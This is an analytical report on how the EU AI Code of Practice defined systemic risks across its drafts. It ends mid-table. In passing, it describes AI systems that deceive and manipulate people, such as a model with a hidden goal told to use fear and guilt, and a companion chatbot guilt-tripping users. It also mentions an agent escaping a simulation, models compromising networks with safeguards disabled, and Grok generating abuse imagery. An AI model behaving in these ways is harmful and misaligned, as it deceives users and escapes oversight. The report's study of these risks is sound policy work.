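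Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition does not easily fit an agent that accidentally escaped from a simulation, but it may fit a test in which a company deliberately gave an agent access to the live internet.

The Code is hardest to apply to models that a company never sells. It requires a full assessment before a model is placed on the market, so a company might argue that it never has to complete one for a model it doesn't sell. These models matter most for automated research, since developers often use their newest models internally first.

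The Commission can point to Recital 97 of the AI Act, which treats a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service as having placed the model on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission's answers explain that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a provider that used one of its most advanced models for its own AI research would have to assess loss of control, even if no customer ever used the model. The reading rests on a recital and on guidance that does not bind the courts.

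## Cyber offence, weapons and manipulation: entries that stayed but were narrowed

Cyber offence, weapons and manipulation were on the main list in all four texts, so every version obliged signatories to assess them. The chairs rewrote all three entries, and the wording determines what a provider must test and which harms it may leave aside. In November 2024 the entries named broad subjects, such as offensive cyber capabilities, but by July 2025 each described a particular harm and included cases where a model makes that harm significantly easier or worse. This narrowed the cyber offence and manipulation entries. The weapons entry gained a similar threshold but also became broader, because it now includes accidents.

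| Text | Cyber offence | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Risks "related to" offensive capabilities | "Dual-use science risks" that enable weapons attacks | Large-scale persuasion and manipulation; large-scale disinformation or misinformation |
| Second draft | Capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Enabling weapons attacks, for example by significantly lowering barriers | Large-scale manipulation "specific to high-impact capabilities" |
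| Third draft | Almost unchanged | Enabling attacks or accidents, by significantly lowering barriers or by increasing impact | Targeted distortion of behaviour that causes significant harm on a large scale |
| Final text | Enabling such attacks, including by significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact | As before, but the increase in impact must also be significant | Strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

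The chairs hardly explained the new wording. In the third draft they wrote only that they had "refined and expanded" the descriptions of the risks. They said more in an online explainer, quoted in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organisations. The chairs wanted to keep compliance simple, so they built on the kind of safety framework that several developers had already adopted. The signatories were objecting to the treatment of fundamental rights, but the chairs' reason also fits the cyber and weapons entries, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already measured danger partly by how much a model would help an attacker.

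### Cyber offence

In the European Commission's first draft, the cyber offence entry covered risks "related to offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in. Under this wording, a provider could have established that the risk existed by testing the model's skill alone. It would have considered who might misuse the skill, and with what result, only when it analysed the pathways to harm. The entry also did not distinguish attackers from security teams who look for the same flaws to repair them.

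In December 2024 the chairs limited the cyber offence entry to capabilities that could enable "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example on critical infrastructure. A provider now had to connect its model's hacking skills with an attack of that kind, rather than only report that the model had solved a set of hacking exercises. It also had to explain which parts of a large operation the model could carry out and which would still need people.

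The adjectives "large-scale" and "sophisticated" exclude a good deal of ordinary crime. In the third draft's glossary, the chairs counted ransomware and phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money, as cyberattacks. But if a model writes phishing messages for thousands of petty criminals, the attacks are large-scale only in total and none of them is sophisticated, so a provider could argue that they fall outside the entry. A skilled break-in at one small company might also fall outside it, because it is sophisticated but not large-scale.

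In the final *Code of Practice*, the entry covers "risks from enabling" these attacks, and capabilities such as automated vulnerability discovery have become examples of how a model might enable them. The chairs also extended the entry to models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact of offensive operations. A model that is useful only to professional hackers might increase the impact of attacks without lowering the barriers to entry.

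A test of the model's skill alone cannot settle either question. The most direct evidence would come from comparing people who attempt the same intrusion with and without the model, using beginners to measure the barriers and professionals to measure the impact. The chairs listed these comparisons, known as human uplift studies, as an example of an evaluation method, but signatories may choose others.

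"Enabling" also suggests that someone other than the model carries out the attack. An agent that breaks into a system without being asked fits the entry on loss of control better, although nothing in the cyber entry excludes it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether standard tests can show compliance with the Code, notes that the Code does not map the four risks to particular capabilities and tendencies, and so provides its own map. For cyber offence, it combines knowledge of vulnerabilities with tendencies to use capabilities destructively and to disregard the law. Those tendencies matter most when a model acts alone, whereas it is more useful to know whether the model will comply when a criminal gives the orders.

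Models are no longer far from the final thresholds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a well-secured simulated network without human help in every completed run. The testers had planted no route in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Compromising one network is not a large-scale attack, but a person who can run such a model against many networks at once needs far fewer experts to carry one out. A provider assessing a model like this before safeguards could hardly conclude that it leaves the barriers to such attacks unchanged.

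### Weapons and accidents

The first draft's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerned "dual-use science", meaning knowledge that serves both research and weapons. It covered attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but did not specify how much a model had to contribute. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave "significantly lowering the barriers of entry" as an example. Recital 110 of the AI Act already mentions lower barriers, and the draft added "significantly". It also added a note to protect legitimate scientific research.

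The European Commission's third draft extended the weapons entry to accidents and to models that increase a weapon's potential impact. The wording on impact did not include "significantly" until the final text, so for four months the entry was stricter about helping experts than about helping beginners. The final entry also covers the release and distribution of weapons, and "materials" as well as weapons. It no longer includes the note on research, but in a recital to the final text signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce biological dangers "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

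Adding accidents changed the kind of evidence a provider needs. Wrong instructions for making a nerve agent make an attack less likely, but wrong instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen may cause an accident if a laboratory technician follows them. Besides testing whether its model knows enough to help an attacker, a provider would therefore need to know how often the model is confidently wrong about safety and whether people in laboratories rely on it.

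Unlike the cyber entry, the weapons entry has no scale requirement. It would cover killing one person with a chemical agent, although the provider would still estimate the severity and could find it low. The chairs did not explain the difference. They may have thought that such attacks are grave enough to need no further limit, whereas small cyberattacks happen every day.

For attacks, an uplift study would typically have two groups with similar training work through the steps of a task, with only one group having access to the model. Evaluators cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes. The chairs allow for this, and their example methods include proxy evaluations for classified materials. The results become less certain as the substitute gets further from the real task.

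### The baseline for "significantly"

Both entries depend on a comparison, but neither specifies what the provider should compare its model with. If a model gives correct instructions for producing a toxin, the help is large compared with a general web search, smaller compared with a specialist textbook, and perhaps nothing compared with a rival model that anyone can download. The chairs suggest analysing the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information about a risk.

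If providers compare their models with those of competitors, each can conclude that its own model adds little, even while the help available to an attacker grows each year. Comparing with the tools people had before such models existed would avoid this, but it would make almost every advanced model look dangerous, including one that changes nothing in practice. Providers can reasonably report both comparisons, and the AI Office could ask for them.

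Other provisions limit how much a provider can gain by choosing a convenient baseline. It must define the risk tiers for these entries by what the model can do, not only by how it compares with others. Its testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as likely attackers would. The chairs considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. However, the provider may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", and two companies with the same results could choose different words.

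### Four versions of manipulation

The manipulation entry changed most. In November 2024 it covered "large-scale persuasion and manipulation" and large-scale disinformation or misinformation that threatened democratic values and human rights. The chairs' examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The entry also covered ordinary persuasion, so a model that helped every party write better campaign leaflets might have counted.

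In December the chairs removed persuasion from the title, added "harmful", and dropped disinformation and misinformation as separate subjects. They also wrote the specificity test into this entry alone, requiring the manipulation to be specific to high-impact capabilities "such as autonomy, persuasion, and manipulation". Their new examples, election interference and "coordinated and sophisticated" campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour, both involve somebody who wants to mislead people.

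The third draft borrowed much of its wording from the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5. The model had to enable a targeted distortion of behaviour that led people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm on a large scale". Changing people's beliefs no longer counted unless it led to a decision, so a campaign that convinced millions of people of a falsehood without changing how they voted or spent their money would have been hard to include.

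The chairs then added a guide that required far less evidence than the definition above it, under which a provider had to connect its model with significant harm on a large scale. According to the guide, the risk exists if it "cannot, without reasonable doubt, be ruled out" that a system built on the model could use the techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on the ban, whatever the intention of the company behind the system. A provider could hardly have ruled this out, because almost any fluent chatbot can deceive someone if a user instructs it to. Under the guide, every advanced model would therefore have presented this risk.

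The final text has neither the guide nor the requirement of significant harm. The guide was of little use because manipulation was on the main list, so signatories had to assess it anyway, and a rule that gives the same answer for every model cannot help a provider judge the size of the risk. The requirement of harm would have been difficult to test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, explains that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to participants, so they have to measure milder effects. The study also describes the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That is true of Article 5 and the third draft, but the final entry puts more weight on methods, such as deception and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

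The final entry covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so deceiving a single central banker could be enough. A model contributes to the risk if, for instance, it significantly enhances the ability to persuade, particularly in multi-turn conversations.

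The word "strategic" means the final entry may not cover manipulation that nobody intended. For example, a companion chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations might make lonely users feel guilty when they try to leave. In the third draft, the company's intention was irrelevant, and the entry named the model's own propensity to manipulate. Under the final text, a provider could argue that nobody has a strategy, or that the product does not target a large population. The provider could also accept that a model can behave strategically without its developer intending it. The chairs still list the tendency to manipulate or deceive among the sources of risk, so a signatory has reason to look for it, but the entry itself mentions only capabilities.

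### Misinformation that nobody intends

The main thing removed from the entry was unintended misinformation. Suppose a popular chatbot gives many voters the wrong registration deadline. Under the first draft, signatories would have had to treat this as a systemic risk, because it would have been large-scale misinformation with a risk to democratic values. From December the entry no longer covered it, because the chatbot's mistake would not be manipulation. The closest description was "harm caused by model malfunction or bias" on the secondary list.

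The third draft's secondary list included "false content", and the final text keeps it, alongside democratic processes, among the examples for the compulsory search for risks. In July the chairs also added the tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information" to the sources of risk. A signatory should therefore consider its chatbot's errors, but it may conclude that they are not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since weaker models make mistakes too.

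The same revision removed two other examples, loss of trust in the media and the simplification of knowledge. Both can happen without false statements: if millions of people ask the same few models and get similar short answers, they may read fewer newspapers and encounter fewer points of view, even if every answer is accurate. A provider can't measure such an effect in the weeks before a release. The revision also introduced the criterion that providers should be able to assess a listed risk, which may be why it removed these examples, but the chairs gave no reason.

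In March, three months after misinformation had left the manipulation entry, the drafters argued that other laws deal better with some risks. That argument is only partly convincing here, because the Digital Services Act covers a wrong date given in a private chat only if the chatbot counts as a very large platform or search engine. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) also notes that the manipulation entry overlaps with the risks covered by that Act, yet manipulation stayed on the main list.

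### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether the manipulation entry fits what models do. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

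The results support the chairs' emphasis on conversation. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, more than a third of the effect remained. The case for naming personalised targeting is weaker, because giving a model information about the participant never added more than one point.

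It is less clear whether persuasion is specific to the most advanced capabilities. When the researchers gave models the same training for conversation, larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI added afterwards were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a small model that anyone can download generate at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

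Manipulation would therefore struggle to pass a strict reading of the specificity test, just as discrimination did. It does somewhat better than discrimination on the looser reading, because persuasiveness increases with scale, while the hiring studies found little sign that bias does. The chairs never had to make this comparison in public, and the experiments appeared after they had settled the list.

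Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They rated 81 percent as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, against 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of these methods, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. So people running a campaign can spread misinformation without intending to. The final entry would still cover their campaign if it aimed to change the views of a large population, but not the same errors in an ordinary conversation.

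The results also suggest that providers cannot rely on more capable models to solve the problem. Larger models were more accurate when their later training was the same, but GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30 percent of the time in one experiment, about as often as a far smaller model. The older GPT-3.5 did about 13 points better than GPT-4.5.

The words "significantly enhancing" are best judged by comparing chatbots with methods that campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots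 by 20.3, about 50% more. On this evidence, a provider would struggle to call the enhancement insignificant. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Outside a paid survey, many people would end the conversation sooner.

Neither experiment distinguished manipulation from persuasion with good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments and food supplements. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy discussions, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one such technique when it had this instruction, and 8.8 percent did when it had only the hidden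 goal.

Using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more effective. On policy questions, both versions of the model changed more minds than written information did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. A provider therefore cannot infer the effect on people from how often its model uses these techniques, or the reverse, and has to test both. Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the study included no EU country.

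The wording of the harmful manipulation entry does not settle what providers should test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the taskforce where signatories discuss the Code with the Commission. Signatories were still considering how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, and one possibility was AI-generated content that circulates widely. If they adopt that scenario, they will test for part of what the chairs removed from the entry in December 2024, but only where someone uses the content to manipulate.

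## Privacy, sexual abuse imagery and other risks that never reached the main list

Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions privacy as well as discrimination, but the chairs kept privacy on the secondary list in all four texts, along with major accidents, environmental damage and economic harm. In December 2024 they added sexual abuse imagery to that list. About a year later, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce such images in huge numbers. Because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, the episode is a good test of whether putting a risk on the secondary list has any practical effect.

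### How the examples changed

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Large-scale infringements and surveillance | Infringements and surveillance | Privacy and personal data | Privacy and personal data |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Open question | Example of illegal or harmful content | Risk to fundamental rights | Example of illegal or harmful content |
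| Reliance on a few models | Absent | "Single points of failures" | Absent | Absent |
| Economy | Economic security and stability | Economic stability | Financial stability | Economic security |
| Human agency | Included | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Mental health | Only as part of public health | Only as part of public health | Only as part of public health | Public mental health |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Included |

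In the European Commission's first draft, the secondary list named only two specific risks, major accidents and "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance". The other entries were broad fields in which a model might do harm. The chairs kept "surveillance" in the December draft but dropped it without explanation in March, when the entry became "privacy and the protection of personal data".

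A chatbot that reveals someone's home address from its training data harms that person's privacy, but an old and weak model can do the same. By contrast, a government that wants to find its critics in millions of private messages needs software that understands what people write. The chairs therefore removed surveillance, the privacy harm most likely to pass the specificity test, and kept data protection harms, which the GDPR already covers. A signatory could still identify surveillance as a risk through the sources of risk in the final *Code of Practice*, which include "scalability", with high-volume data processing as an example.

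Dependence on a few models appeared only in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If hospitals, banks and tax offices all use products built on the same model, they could all be disrupted when it fails or its provider withdraws it. The damage would come from the model's market share, not from misuse or a dangerous ability. A single provider would struggle to assess this risk because it knows its own customers but not whether they have a rival's model in reserve. The nearest entry in the final text is the risk to critical sectors and infrastructure. Concentration of power, which the chairs added in July, is a different risk, because a service can fail without anyone gaining control.

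The addition of public mental health matched a change in the rules on serious incidents. The March draft required signatories to report serious harm to a person's "health", and the July version specified "mental and/or physical" health. A provider must therefore report to the AI Office if its chatbot's involvement leads to a user's severe breakdown, as it must for a breach of fundamental rights.

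### The reason for leaving the list open

In their note on the secondary list in the European Commission's third draft, the chairs wrote that leaving room for further risks would keep the Code "future-proof" and avoid "locking in" too few risks, or too few methods for dealing with them, while uncertainty was high.

The reason is convincing for dangers that nobody has yet described, and it suits a document that is hard to amend. In the same draft, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code every two years. They recommended emergency updates only to prevent or limit an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, and had not worked out how to issue them. Signatories would also have to sign any new version, so a company could refuse to accept a longer main list.

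But that reason does not explain why a known risk belongs on one list and not the other. The chairs could have added an entry to the main list and still left the secondary list open. Uncertainty did not keep a risk off the main list either, since loss of control was on it when methods for assessing it were still at an early stage.

Uncertainty is an especially weak reason for leaving abuse imagery off the main list. EU law already defined child sexual abuse material, and a provider can count how often its model refuses requests to undress a person in a photograph. The chairs must have left it out either because the risk was not specific to the most advanced capabilities or because other laws dealt with it better, but they did not say which.

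### An open question from November 2024

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "non-consensual intimate imagery", which means sexual or nude images of real people who have not agreed to them. They singled out no other harms in their questions about the list. In December they named both kinds of imagery on the secondary list, and both stayed there.

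In the final text, signatories draw on examples such as illegal and hateful content, "including" risks from both kinds of imagery. This wording is slightly stronger than it looks, because the chairs' glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A signatory that considered illegal content but ignored abuse imagery would therefore have done less than it promised.

A provider could still decide that the risk was not systemic. Small image generators can undress a person in a photograph, so the harm fails the specificity test if the test is read strictly. On a looser reading, the provider would have to ask whether a more advanced model makes the harm markedly worse, for example because anyone can now get a realistic result from one photograph and one sentence.

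### The Grok images and the Digital Services Act

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people in late 2025 and early 2026. Grok produced images of children undressed and in sexualised poses, and at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse appeared on the platform. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

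Weak safeguards and a large audience seem to explain this scale better than any technical lead. According to Vergnolle, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, while its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of that year. She concludes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built". This supports the view that the harm was not specific to frontier capabilities. It also shows that a risk can do serious damage without being specific to those capabilities.

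Politicians turned first to the Digital Services Act. In Renew Europe's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026), published on 8 January, Veronika Cifrová, a member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to open proceedings under the Act's rules on protecting minors and managing systemic risks. The Commission did so on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to users' well-being, and whether X had sent it a special risk report before introducing the new functions.

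Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, because each of its three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system. The investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

Her finding is a warning for the Code too, because signatories decide for themselves which unlisted risks are systemic. X assessed its own risks under a binding law, with outside auditors, and left out the product that caused the scandal.

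The platform law has other limits. An official named Agarwal told members of Parliament that it regulates platforms' systems and processes, not individual images, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. National authorities can order a platform to remove a particular image, sometimes within hours, but only after the image has been made. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* reports that the harmful functions also remained available on Grok's own website while pressure on X grew.

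### Who invoked the Code

*Grok Unleashed* is also the clearest attempt to apply the Code to the case. In it, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, argued that xAI had committed itself to identifying risks from both kinds of imagery by signing the safety chapter. xAI signed only that chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

The passage on abuse imagery is in Appendix 1.1, among the examples of risks to consider when compiling a list of possible risks. AI Forensics mistakenly placed it in Appendix 1.4, which contains the four risks that every signatory must assess. xAI had therefore promised to consider abuse imagery when it compiled its list, but could then have dismissed it. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* more accurately describes the imagery as a relevant risk to consider, and notes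 that providers need to identify only certain risks for assessment and mitigation.

AI Forensics also suggested that Grok's reach through X might bring its model under the systemic-risk rules regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model on the basis of its impact. Such a classification would require xAI to look for systemic risks, but it would not determine whether abuse imagery is one of them.

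The Commission mentioned neither the Code nor the AI Act in its summary of the investigation. It had little to gain from them in January 2026, because it could not fine model providers under the Act until August. Putting abuse imagery on the main list would not have guaranteed a different result either. xAI would have had to test for it and hold Grok back until the risk was acceptable, but xAI itself would have decided what was acceptable. The Code also requires capability-based tiers for listed risks, which suit abuse imagery badly because any competent image editor can produce it. The danger depends instead on what the provider's safeguards stop.

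The Code could still have had some effect outside public view. If Grok's images led to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the systemic-risk rules covered the model, xAI had to report the incident to the AI Office. The Code does not oblige signatories to publish such reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI sent one. Other signatories whose models have image functions must now take the episode into account when they search for risks, because they have to consider what is known about similar models.

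### The ban in the AI Act

On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban "nudity" apps under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). The Commission was supposed to review the Act's list of prohibited practices every year, but missed its first deadline in August 2025. On 16 January, the Green lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky also asked for better coverage of generative AI in the platform rules (Bertuzzi, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban (European Newsroom, *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*).

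The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not cover the subject. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the Member States, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament added its own version at the same time. The two institutions agreed on 7 May. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

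Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's two new prohibitions. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

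Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the negotiations for Parliament, called this "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is true for nudification apps, but for general chatbots it works more like a safety requirement. Providers may sell a general chatbot if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

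A ban suited this harm better than an amendment to the Code would have. It applies to every provider, including the makers of small apps that would never sign the Code, and it covers even a single image. No one has to prove that the harm is systemic or specific to advanced models. The chairs' argument that other laws deal better with some risks is therefore much stronger for abuse imagery today than it was in March 2025, when the AI Act included a duty to label deepfakes but, as Tech Policy Press notes, set no hard limits on creating these images.

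Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced its existing rules. She has a good case about X, because Grok's risks should have been properly assessed before its launch. But the Digital Services Act was unlikely to stop a small undressing app or a chatbot on its own website.

Neither law deals directly with a company that only supplies a model. The new prohibitions concern AI systems, so when another firm builds an undressing app on a general-purpose model, the clearest liability falls on the app's provider and its users. This is true even if the model's developer trained it on sexual images and released it with safeguards that anyone can remove. If the model is in the systemic-risk class and the developer has signed the Code, the developer must at least consider abuse imagery before release.

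## What companies, civil society and lawmakers asked for

In spring 2025, campaigners asked the Commission to add risks to the main list, including abuse imagery, discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. Eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act made a similar demand. Google and Microsoft had already pressed for a shorter list, and in March the chairs removed discrimination from the main list. In July the chairs kept the list at four entries but required a wider search for other risks, which campaigners had wanted and at least one trade association disliked. The order of events fits several explanations for these changes, and the chairs have published too little to show which is right.

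### Civil society's case for a longer list

Civil society groups wanted more on the list from the start. After the first draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation that took part in three of the four working groups, asked the chairs to add "fundamental rights violations at scale" (CAIDP). CDT Europe wanted a broader entry on discrimination. It thought that "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and that "illegal" was too narrow because nobody yet knew how equality law applied to these models. The chairs kept both words in December.

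CDT Europe's concern about "large-scale" depends on how the term is read. The Act requires that a systemic risk can spread at scale along the value chain, which refers to how far the harm spreads, not the size of the group it affects. A model that disadvantages Roma applicants in every product built on it would qualify, and a note saying so would have met the concern without deleting the word.

After the third draft, CAIDP called it "UNACCEPTABLE" to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional, and argued that this contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act. That article requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that have clear objectives and take account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people. It supports a demand that the chairs listen to victims of discrimination, but it does not specify which risks the list must include.

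The fullest statement of the case is the joint letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*. Its 16 signatories included ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, the European Writers' Council and several academics. They asked the Commission to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list. Leaving these risks in an appendix of "potential considerations", they argued, would have six consequences:

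1. Risk assessment would change from "investigation and discovery" into an optional selection by the provider.
2. Responsibility would shift from model developers to the companies that build products on their models.
3. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified.
4. Providers could withhold information from those companies about risks they had not selected.
5. The Code would be a poor model for a technical standard, because it would not indicate where an investigation of fundamental rights should start.
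6. The EU would diverge from the International AI Safety Report, which counts biased outputs, abuse imagery and privacy violations among the well-established harms.

The objection about risk selection was largely accurate, because the March draft required signatories to select an unlisted risk only if they could reasonably foresee it. The point about outside assessors was also correct, and still applies to the final text. The fear that information would be withheld was exaggerated, because Article 53 requires developers to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to downstream companies even if they have not identified a systemic risk.

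The argument about standards is that an omission in 2025 could outlast the Code. The Code is meant to last only until a harmonised standard replaces it, and the people who write that standard will probably start from the Code's list. The comparison with the International AI Safety Report is less helpful, because good evidence that a harm exists does not show that the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

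The signatories also responded to the chairs' wish to make compliance easy by building on existing company frameworks. The chairs' explainer had cited those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. According to the signatories, only one of these aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, and Google and Meta left out bias altogether. If the chairs started from what companies already assessed, they would also leave out what companies had chosen to omit. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which correspond closely to the four entries that survived. But the frameworks cannot fully explain the list, since the chairs had included discrimination in two drafts without relying on them.

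Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, it left because of the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, told Eunews that the Code lacked "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information.

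Bruttin was right if a concrete provision means a firm duty, because the March draft mentioned false content only on the secondary list. In July the chairs added the tendency to produce misinformation to the sources of risk. This was close to what Reporters Without Borders had asked for, but it came three months after the organisation had left and did not create a separate entry.

### The negotiators' letter to the Commission

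On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, eight negotiators of the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council as a Spanish minister. Benifei and the other six were current or former members of Parliament from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the eight wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". They asked her to reject any Code that did not protect against these risks.

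The signatories' main legal argument was that the chairs had confused the criteria for classifying models with the risks themselves. They said that capabilities, or size and reach, determine whether a model falls under the extra duties, and that once it does, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess a broad range of risks as soon as the Commission has designated them.

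In one respect, the analogy with the Digital Services Act weakens the signatories' case. That act lists the categories of systemic risk itself, including risks to fundamental rights, whereas the AI Act gives a definition with a condition and leaves the list to codes of practice. The signatories quoted the part of the definition that mentions fundamental rights but left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", on which the chairs had based their reading. They therefore never explained what those words mean if they do not limit the risks.

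The signatories also cited case law under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules of an EU law. Those judgments concern powers to adopt binding measures, whereas the Code is voluntary and cannot change what Article 55 requires. The argument is stronger as a point about practice, because if the Commission mainly checks whether providers that signed the Code follow it, a risk the Code treats lightly will get little attention, whatever the Act requires.

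The final negotiations took place behind closed doors, so agreement among eight participants from across party lines is good evidence of what many negotiators thought they had settled. Judges would still rely mainly on the wording and the recitals, and recital 110 supports the letter better than the participants' recollections do. The description "entirely voluntary" was too strong, since the March draft required providers to assess unlisted risks under certain conditions. But the chairs had written that providers "may choose" to assess additional risks.

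Besides objecting to the treatment of fundamental rights, the signatories considered any hierarchy of systemic risks incompatible with the Act, according to *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (Bertuzzi, 2025). On that view, adding discrimination to the main list would not have been enough, because the secondary list would have remained.

Benifei and other former negotiators met AI Office staff on the day they sent the letter. Benifei told Fortune that the issues "have been considered, and so there is space for improvement" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, acknowledged the letter's strong wording on the law's scope and its suggestions for better language, and the Commission withheld its position until the final draft.

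### What companies objected to

Much of the companies' criticism was about subjects other than which risks were on the list. Google and Microsoft also lobbied the German government, and their papers are public because lobbyists file them in Germany's register. Three of these papers show how the criticism was divided between the list and other subjects.

| Paper | On the risks | On outside testing | On copyright |
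|---|---|---|---|
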